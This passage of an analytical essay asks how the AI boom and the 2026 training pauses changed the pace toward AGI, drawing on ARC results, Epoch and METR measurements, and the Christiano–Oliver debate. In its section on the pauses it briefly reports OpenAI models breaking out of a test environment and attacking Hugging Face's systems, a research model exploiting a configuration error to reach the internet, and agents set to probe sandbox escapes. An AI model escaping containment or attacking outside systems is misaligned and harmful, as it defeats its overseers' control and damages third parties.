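Two other researchers share his doubts about language models. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was still calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in September 2026. He thinks a system must learn how the physical world behaves and use that knowledge to plan. Richard Sutton, who won the same award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that language models imitate what people say and have no goal in the world against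 which their output can be checked. He expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake language models. Both researchers consider language models the wrong basis for AGI, but neither view implies a delay of any particular length.

ARC was the natural test of Chollet's view. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Most people find the puzzles easy. Mike Knoop, who funded a prize of more than a million dollars with Chollet, expected ARC to take years to solve. They set the target at 85%, the lower end of their estimate of average human performance.

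The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, made the opposite case. He said his friends in the industry expected developers to add deliberate reasoning to language models by rewarding chains of thought that ended in correct answers, and considered this fairly straightforward work for the next couple of years. Chollet replied that this was "an empirical question so we'll see".

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 passed the target within six months, in December 2024, long before Knoop expected anyone to. It scored 75.7% within the contest's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. In their announcement, the contest organisers called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, and the prize rules required an open model, so it could not win.

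Chollet's team then made harder tests, and language-model systems came to score well on those too. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has more complicated grid puzzles. Google reported in February 2026 that its Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on it. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, launched the games in March 2026, it reported a best score below 1% for frontier models. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% on another that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

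These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models lead nowhere. Each test was meant to require new ideas, and each time a system built around a language model improved quickly. Chollet could fairly answer that new ideas did come. A reasoning model tries out steps, checks them and goes back, which resembles the mix of intuition and search he had recommended. If so, he was right that fitting a larger curve would not be enough, but wrong that the boom was keeping people from finding what was missing, since the companies accused of crowding out other research found it themselves.

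The scores don't show whether another method would have achieved the same results sooner, because nobody put the same money into program synthesis or LeCun's approach. The foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI, and a high score on small games is weak evidence of whether a system can keep learning through months of work, which is Sutton's concern. Companies also had good reason to work on a famous test.

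However, the setback of five to ten years that Chollet claims is possible only if AGI arrives no earlier than 2028, or 2033 for the longer figure. OpenAI could hardly have diverted the field before the excitement over ChatGPT, so without that diversion, research would have followed the same path until about the start of 2023 and could not have produced AGI before then. Even the 2028 and 2033 dates assume that the alternative method would have succeeded almost at once. The sooner language-model systems reach general intelligence, the smaller the delay could have been. If they stall for a decade, his estimate becomes more believable.

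A falling share of attention also need not mean less research on alternatives. Suppose 80% of 10,000 papers were unrelated to language models before the boom, and 40% of 20,000 were unrelated afterwards. Both come to 8,000 papers. The boom has even helped some of its critics raise money. LeCun left Meta to found a company that works on his own approach, and investors who had seen what AI could earn were ready to back it. Chollet's complaint is strongest for expensive experiments, which have to compete with language models for the same chips and people.

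### Laws, data centres and state support

ChatGPT made AI visible to voters and legislators. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, the draft had no special rules for general-purpose models. The final act of 2024 does. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to document how they train them, and developers of the most powerful models have further duties. Such rules take up staff time, but there is no good measurement of how much they have slowed research. The effect on capabilities has probably been small, because writing documents costs very little compared with a training run. Delaying a product's launch in Europe affects adoption there but does not make the model less capable.

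Local opposition can slow construction more directly. Data Center Watch, which tracks such opposition in the United States, counted $18 billion of data-centre projects that opponents blocked and $46 billion that they delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents object to the noise, the water use and the effect on electricity bills. The total is large beside the roughly $250 billion that the biggest cloud companies invested worldwide in 2024, although the two figures are not directly comparable because a project's cost is spread over several years. Developers can also build elsewhere, so the planned computing capacity usually still comes into use, though later or in a less convenient place.

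Governments have also tried to speed AI up. In February 2025, about three weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the European Union announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of AI investment, as Martens notes. The plan covers several years, while four American companies invested about $410 billion in 2025 alone. Public money on this scale adds to the supply of computing power but does not determine how fast it grows. Governments may have more influence through permits for power lines and data centres, since money alone cannot increase the electricity supply quickly.

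### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 the leading developers slowed some of their own work. The first pause came after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

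A second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it began on 20 September.

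On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to make its behaviour more reliable. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, it will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to help improve later ones.

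| Company | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks in summer 2026 |
| OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement-learning run | At most about 39 days, to 28 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |
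| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model |

OpenAI's hold on the run lasted at most 39 days. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and restarted the run on 28 August, but did not say when between those dates the hold began. It lost 25 days of reinforcement learning on its release models and up to 50 days on its largest run. Anthropic's delay and waiting period add up to at least eight weeks for the next model if they do not overlap.

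The delays add up to about 15 weeks only if OpenAI and Anthropic were each in the lead when they paused and made up none of the lost time. Neither condition is likely to hold. A pause by a company that is behind does not delay the frontier. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover some of the delay but by no means all of it. A reasonable estimate is that the pauses announced by the end of November 2026 will delay the most advanced models by one to two months. Amodei has said he will extend Anthropic's pause if the safety work is not good enough by January.

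AI is also advancing faster than it used to. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites an outside review that found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

Some safety measures will keep using computing power and staff after the pauses end. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the inference it covers. If this applied to all of the company's computing, the same chips would do about 17% less work. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, so it would make up the difference in around seven weeks. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are to follow.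 Their work may still improve capabilities indirectly, since a model that does what people ask is also more useful.

OpenAI stopped because its models had become able to break into other companies' computers. Without the boom, they might have reached that point later, and the pause would have come later too. The delay should therefore be subtracted from any time the boom has gained only to the extent that competition led companies to build such models before they could contain them.

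Support for slowing down has grown inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for a pause itself. On 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

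It is harder for AI companies to keep to a slower pace than to agree on one. OpenAI said that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and called for common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind. Amodei still considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Anthropic's delay did not hurt its share price, however, which rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

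Amodei also wants a law that blocks the training or release of models above certain capability levels until their safeguards have improved to match. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each further step. Either rule could delay advanced AI far longer than the pauses of 2026 did. The length of the delay would depend on how quickly researchers could show that a model was safe, and they have not yet agreed on how to show this.

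## The measured pace of progress and the part AI plays in it

When the leading developers paused in 2026, their models were improving faster than in the boom's first year. Progress on tasks that researchers can score sped up in 2024, around when developers began training reasoning models. It seems to have sped up again since October 2025 inside Anthropic, where AI now does part of the research. Neither change proves that the boom brought advanced AI closer, since a new method or one company catching up with its rivals can also raise the pace.

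### How researchers measure the pace

The ECI puts many benchmarks on one scale by estimating the models' ability and the benchmarks' difficulty together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that works in a similar way, question by question:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two more raise it to 88%. Models with scores on both an old test and a new one link the two, so Epoch AI can compare models that were never tested on the same questions. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5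 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures AI progress by how long the tasks that models can complete take people. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR combined three sets of tasks. The easiest set has 66 small software steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, and the hardest has research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours. METR measures how long skilled people need for each task and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

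A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a human expert an hour. It may finish such a task in minutes, but it is not reliable enough to be left alone with an hour's work. METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which is much shorter.

METR first estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, after adding more long tasks, it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and in March it corrected recent values downwards by up to 20%. Later estimates by several groups are close to four months. The ECI implies a similar rate. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, each doubling of the 80% time horizon has corresponded to a gain of about five ECI points, so a gain of 15 points a year means a doubling every four months. This agreement is less reassuring because both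 measures rely heavily on programming.

METR's scale also has an upper limit. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd points out that the longest task in the set takes 30 hours. He used an Anthropic index to predict that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, would have an 80% time horizon of about six hours, which would have meant six months of progress in two months. Naam reports that METR's chart shows four hours. For the 50% time horizon, METR could say only that it was at least 16 hours, and it considers anything above that unreliable. In METR's latest review of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

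### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of 90%. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon from October 2024. The table lists some of the models that set ECI records.

| Release | Model | ECI | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.6 | 104–122 |
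| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 115–133 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.6 | 118–131 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 | 125–134 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 140–144 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 146.8 | 144–149 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | Fixed |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 152–158 |

In the 16 months after ChatGPT's release, the record rose by about eight points. Seven of those points came from GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training before the boom began. Models trained during the boom had added less than one point by the end of March 2024, far less than the uncertainty in the scores. The boom's first 16 months therefore show no jump. This is roughly what one would expect given the delays in buying and installing chips, since the first chips bought with the new money were only starting to run around the end of 2023.

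The pace before the boom is much harder to establish. The ranges for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are each 18 points wide, which is more than a year of progress at the recent rate. The highest-scoring models from before ChatGPT's release also span only five months, from December 2021 to April 2022.

The choice of starting point therefore makes a large difference. GLaM, a Google model from December 2021, scored 109.0. The record rose 16.8 points in the 15 months from GLaM to GPT-4, or about 13 points a year, nearly as fast as it has risen since 2024. Measured from GLaM, progress appears to have been fast already before the boom, almost stopped for a year after GPT-4, and then resumed. The uncertainty ranges are too wide to confirm or rule out this history. The figure of 8 points a year describes 2022 to early 2024 reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to how fast AI would have kept improving without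 the boom.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether the acceleration was just a product of the dates chosen. It used four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, its own mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Each curve was fitted to the data up to a certain point and used to predict later scores, and the process was repeated with progressively more data. Epoch judged the curves mainly by their error in predictions up to six months ahead.

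On three of the four measures, curves that allow for acceleration predicted better than a single straight line. The best used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. In a later comparison on the ECI, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models gained about 14 points a year, against 6 for non-reasoning models. But several other curves predicted almost as well as the best one, so it is unclear from these data whether progress is still accelerating or has settled at a faster pace.

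WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts at working code, with no outside tools, and developers have not trained their models for such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could have gone unnoticed. The exception still matters because the other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where developers can automatically check answers and reward correct ones. Progress elsewhere may have sped up less or not at all.

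### A new method or delayed money

By 2024, companies were using the chips they had bought with the boom's first money, and that year OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model.

The computing power used in training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, as it had before. It should have grown faster if delayed money had been the main cause. Non-reasoning models should also have improved faster, but GPT-4.5, a very large one from February 2025, has an ECI score of 137.2, five points below o1, which came out two months earlier. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scores 13 points higher. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on GPT-4o, later training raised that model's score from 128 to 150.

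That evidence favours the new method, but it is less conclusive than it looks. After 2024, developers put their best people and much of their computing power into reasoning models, so non-reasoning models may have fallen behind partly through neglect. Epoch AI also notes that several changes came within a few months of each other: developers used more reinforcement learning, their models wrote out their reasoning, and they spent more computing power on each answer. Using more computing power per answer is expensive, and a company with few chips could not have offered it to millions of people.

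The dates don't match perfectly either. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI previewed o1, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, set a record in May. Epoch AI's fit uses a line with one bend, which cannot represent a sudden jump, so it may have put the bend too early. But the May record was nearly six points above February's best score, so some of the acceleration probably had another cause, possibly the money from the boom.

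The faster pace may also be temporary. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst argues that laboratories have been scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, increasing it tenfold raises the whole budget by only 9%. Once it takes half the budget, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Developers that made several of these cheap increases in 2024 and 2025 cannot repeat them, and progress should slow unless they find another method. Epoch AI's records up to September 2026 do not show a slowdown yet.

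Even if reasoning models caused the acceleration, the boom may have paid for their development. The basic idea predated the boom, since OpenAI had already applied reinforcement learning to language models for InstructGPT. DeepSeek matched o1 within months, but it already knew from o1 that the idea worked. OpenAI had to learn this by experiment, and experiments used most of its large R&D computing budget.

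Customers matter here too, because a model that reasons at length is worth building mainly if somebody will pay for its answers. Reasoning models would therefore probably have come without the boom, but later, and developers would probably have scaled them up more slowly.

### When the product also does research

Most uses of a chatbot help AI research only through the money they bring in. Programming also helps directly, because AI researchers spend much of their time writing and running code. A company that improves its coding product can sell more of it, buy more chips with the revenue, and give its own researchers the same product. If the tool speeds up their work, the next version comes sooner. Anthropic, whose revenue grew more than tenfold in 2025, is the clearest example of this loop.

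In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code into the company's shared software each day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had been steady from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work for longer without help. Anthropic added that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it ignores quality.

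Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes that eight times the code means coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, if each line is worth as much as before. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. A simplified version of the calculation assumes that research depends equally on code and on everything else, such as choosing and interpreting experiments, so that output is proportional to the square root of each. Eight times the code then multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If most of the extra lines are padding and the useful code has only tripled, output is multiplied by about 1.7.

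AI that writes code is still only assisting researchers, and a company would gain far more from AI that could run research projects itself. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it, so the figure is better evidence that Claude's role is growing rapidly than of its exact size.

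Faster research does not necessarily keep making itself faster. The production function for research, introduced above with computing power, shows what would have to be true. Suppose AI does the researchers' work, and the same chips can run more copies of it as algorithmic efficiency *A* improves, so that research labour grows in proportion to *A*. The percentage growth of efficiency then follows

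growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(αλ − β) × *E*^((1 − α)λ)

where *E* is the computing power available for experiments. A larger stock of ideas now has two opposite effects. It provides more AI labour, through αλ, but it also leaves fewer easy ideas to find, through β. Without extra chips, growth speeds up only if αλ is greater than β, which means that λ/β must be greater than 1/α. With the values taken earlier from Cunningham and colleagues, α is about one third and λ/β about 1. The ratio would have to exceed 3, so the loop would fade unless the company kept adding chips.

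These values are rough, and the calculation counts only the number of AI researchers, although better models may also choose better experiments. But it suggests why automating research would not necessarily make the boom's money less important. AI labour is of little use without computing power to test its ideas, and customers and investors currently pay for that computing power.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

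The best outside evidence about this loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They did the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

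METR saw far more than outsiders normally do. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores of unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal documents on research AI had done by itself. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

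The public saw much less. METR gave Anthropic a full report of around 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything not already public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing material, but it admits that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should on a question this important.

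METR's central conclusion is that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has clear instructions and a clear test of success. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of those who worked on the project held this view, but some disagreed.

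The benchmark evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025 the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate depends on choices in the analysis, and the confidence interval does not account for all of them.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) |
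| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3–3) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic, on releasing Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic, on releasing Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |

METR's main figure is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because it includes models that the company has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. The case for a change of pace is weaker without these models. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

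METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because the index understates how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

Epoch AI's scores support that warning. Claude 3 Opus held the ECI record in February 2024. Nineteen months later, Anthropic's best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 146.4, while GPT-5 scored 150. In that period Anthropic's best score rose by about 12.5 points a year and the record by 14.8 points a year. If Anthropic then improved 1.9 times as fast as before, its new pace was only about 1.6 times the record's earlier pace. This calculation is approximate because it mixes two indices, but it suggests that part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with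 the record. Naam makes the same point about the company's public models.

Anthropic had mixed incentives about what to disclose. It was about to sell shares to the public, and news that its products are improving twice as fast may please investors, but it also strengthens the case for regulating the company. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and contrasts them with the figures OpenAI has published about its own research.

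METR's record gives some reason to trust it. In May METR (2026) rejected Anthropic's February case on the risks of automated research as inadequately supported, objecting in part that the company had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could do all of it. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already passed the company's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public version of that risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

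### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's present acceleration. That is a share of the increase in pace, not of all the research. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, Anthropic would still be moving at about 1.18 times its old pace, so AI's contribution would be about 38% of the company's current progress.

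METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute kept growing and improving the models, but its growth did not speed up. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has increased since. Staff told METR that AI helps mostly as an assistant, though there were signs that research by AI alone would soon matter more.

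The staff's own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up one person does not speed up the whole company equally. METR (2026) considers such surveys useful alongside other evidence, but notes that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos. Redwood Research raised similar criticisms in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asking what exactly the question had been and how long people had spent on it.

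A more serious dispute is about computing power for experiments, as distinct from final training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. In the paper's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and R&D compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the company also doubles its R&D compute, progress doubles. Without that extra compute, AI would have to multiply effective labour by about 3.5 to double progress.

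In that last case, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration, measured in logarithms, and the extra chips account for the rest. If METR's 80% really covers both, AI's own share is about 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that it is less than half. Naam reports a compatible result from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but leave open how much AI contributed.

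How much of the acceleration comes from AI and how much from chips matters less for judging the boom's effect than for safety, because money from customers and investors bought the chips for experiments and also helped build the models that now assist the researchers. If Tadepalli is right, more of the acceleration depends directly on continued spending, whereas if METR's first guess is right, more of it would survive a fall in spending, at least for a while, since the company would still have the models.

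METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times with new information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Ajeya Cotra, who made the 2020 forecast of transformative AI and now works at METR, concluded from the report that Anthropic had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The finding surprised many specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, whose model Tadepalli uses, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

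### Tests with clear answers and real work

All of these estimates concern tasks that are easy to check. METR gives this as one reason it may have overstated the acceleration. It says it may also have understated the acceleration, because some growth rates have risen again recently and AECI has sometimes lagged behind models' real-world effects.

Naam argues that the gap between AI's performance on tests and at work is already very large. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI completes tasks that their own staff give it. By his calculation, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from the ECI are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google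 figure.

Part of the gap comes from how METR measures time. It defines a task's length as the time a generally skilled programmer takes to finish it, but a specialist who knows the software may be up to ten times as fast. An hour-long task on METR's scale can therefore take an OpenAI engineer six minutes. Accounting for this difference still leaves a gap of three to four times. Naam attributes the remaining gap to the way people choose benchmark tasks, which must have a clear result and so leave out much of what makes real work difficult.

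The figures from OpenAI and Google have a selection problem of their own. As models improve, staff probably give them longer and vaguer tasks, which holds down the measured success rate. Models with a short time horizon can still have a large effect on research. An assistant that reliably saves a researcher 15 minutes many times a day can speed up a project it could never finish alone, and METR found that most of AI's help at Anthropic was of this kind.

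The arrival of dependable AI depends most on how quickly the time horizon for real work grows. Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap. That gap is seven doublings, which would take 28 months at one doubling every four months. But from June to October 2026, the 80% time horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly than expected from the benchmark trend. This record covers only five months at one company, including the summer when OpenAI twice stopped part of its training.

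## How much later AI would be without the release or the boom

Customers and investors supply most of the money behind AI progress, so how much sooner advanced AI arrives depends on when that money would otherwise have come. The best-known estimates are from an argument in early 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. One side thought the release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, and the other thought eight to 16 weeks.

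### Ten billion dollars or a few weeks

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to early 2021 and helped develop RLHF, the tuning method behind ChatGPT, as a step towards safer AI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he defended that work against the charge that it mainly made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line", because simpler tuning worked nearly as well.

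A critic whom Christiano calls Oliver found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, since it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of that to RLHF, the only substantial difference he saw between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also doubted that anyone else would have done the same soon. Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had built its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

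Christiano replied that the tuning method had little to do with it. OpenAI had designed ChatGPT for ordinary users and let anyone try it, and most people had not noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3. He wrote that this gap between perception and reality "was going to get closed sooner or later", probably when GPT-4 came out.

He also objected that if ChatGPT gets credit for $10 billion, then GPT-3, the Transformer and Microsoft's willingness to back OpenAI should get credit for large sums too, and the total soon exceeds all the variation in AI investment. He later saw a flaw in this objection, because the variances have to add up rather than the effects. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

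The two men disagreed less about the amount of money than about its effect. Oliver put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano had assumed a narrower definition of AI investment but accepted that figure. He guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that AGI would have been delayed by one to four weeks if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

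Oliver counted the $10 billion three to five times as heavily as other AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. He also expected the extra investment to attract more, and thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. Together, these considerations brought his estimate to 8 to 16 weeks. Separately, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when he saw the UBS figure of 100 million monthly users, though that figure was weaker evidence than he supposed.

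Both were guessing. Christiano admitted that he hadn't thought about it much, and Oliver said his multiplier was hugely uncertain.

Their dispute about RLHF bears on who else could have started the boom. Oliver later pointed to the Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had apparently tuned without RLHF. It behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". Another commenter blamed careless tuning, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. If Oliver was right, a rival without RLHF could not have taken ChatGPT's place, and the public might have waited longer for a chatbot it liked.

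### What a given increase in spending buys

The earlier worked example, in which effective compute grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, offers a check on these guesses. If spending permanently rises to *m* times what it would have been, and training compute rises with it, then

time gained in years = log₁₀(*m*) / 1.18

The last column of the table adds the effect of better methods that researchers would eventually find with more experiments. It uses the earlier estimate that a tenfold increase in spending makes algorithms 4.6 times as efficient.

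| Lasting increase in spending | Time gained, same methods | Time gained, with better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 week | 11 days |
| 25% | 1 month | 7 weeks |
| Twofold | 3 months | 5 months |
| Tenfold | 10 months | 17 months |

Christiano's estimate that a 2 to 5% increase in spending gains one to two weeks is close to these figures, but slightly high. Oliver's multiplier raises that increase to 6 to 25%, which gains one to seven weeks. The rest of Oliver's estimate has to come from the race between companies and from investment that attracts more investment. Gaining 16 weeks through money alone would require spending to rise permanently by about two-thirds if methods also improve, or to more than double if they don't.

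The answer also depends on which spending counts, and much of the disagreement is over whether a dollar spent at OpenAI counts the same as a dollar spent on a company's customer-service software. One commenter thought Oliver's total was inflated and guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion in 2023. On that base, $10 billion is a 20% increase, which would mean a gain of three and a half weeks if methods didn't improve. The spending that most directly advances the best models is smaller still, since OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for R&D in 2024. If the leading developers together spent $10 billion a year on research and the release added another $10 billion, the gain would be three to five months.

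All of these gains assume a lasting rise in the level of spending, with everything else fixed. If a developer always spends 25% more than it otherwise would have, it stays one month ahead. If its computing power instead grows 25% faster, by a factor of 6.25 a year rather than 5, it gains another month every year.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, notes that long-range forecasts are much more sensitive to the doubling rate than to constant factors. If time horizons are twice as long as METR measures, every milestone comes about four months earlier, the time one doubling takes. If they double twice as fast, a milestone that was ten years away arrives in five.

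### An earlier product is not an equally earlier AGI

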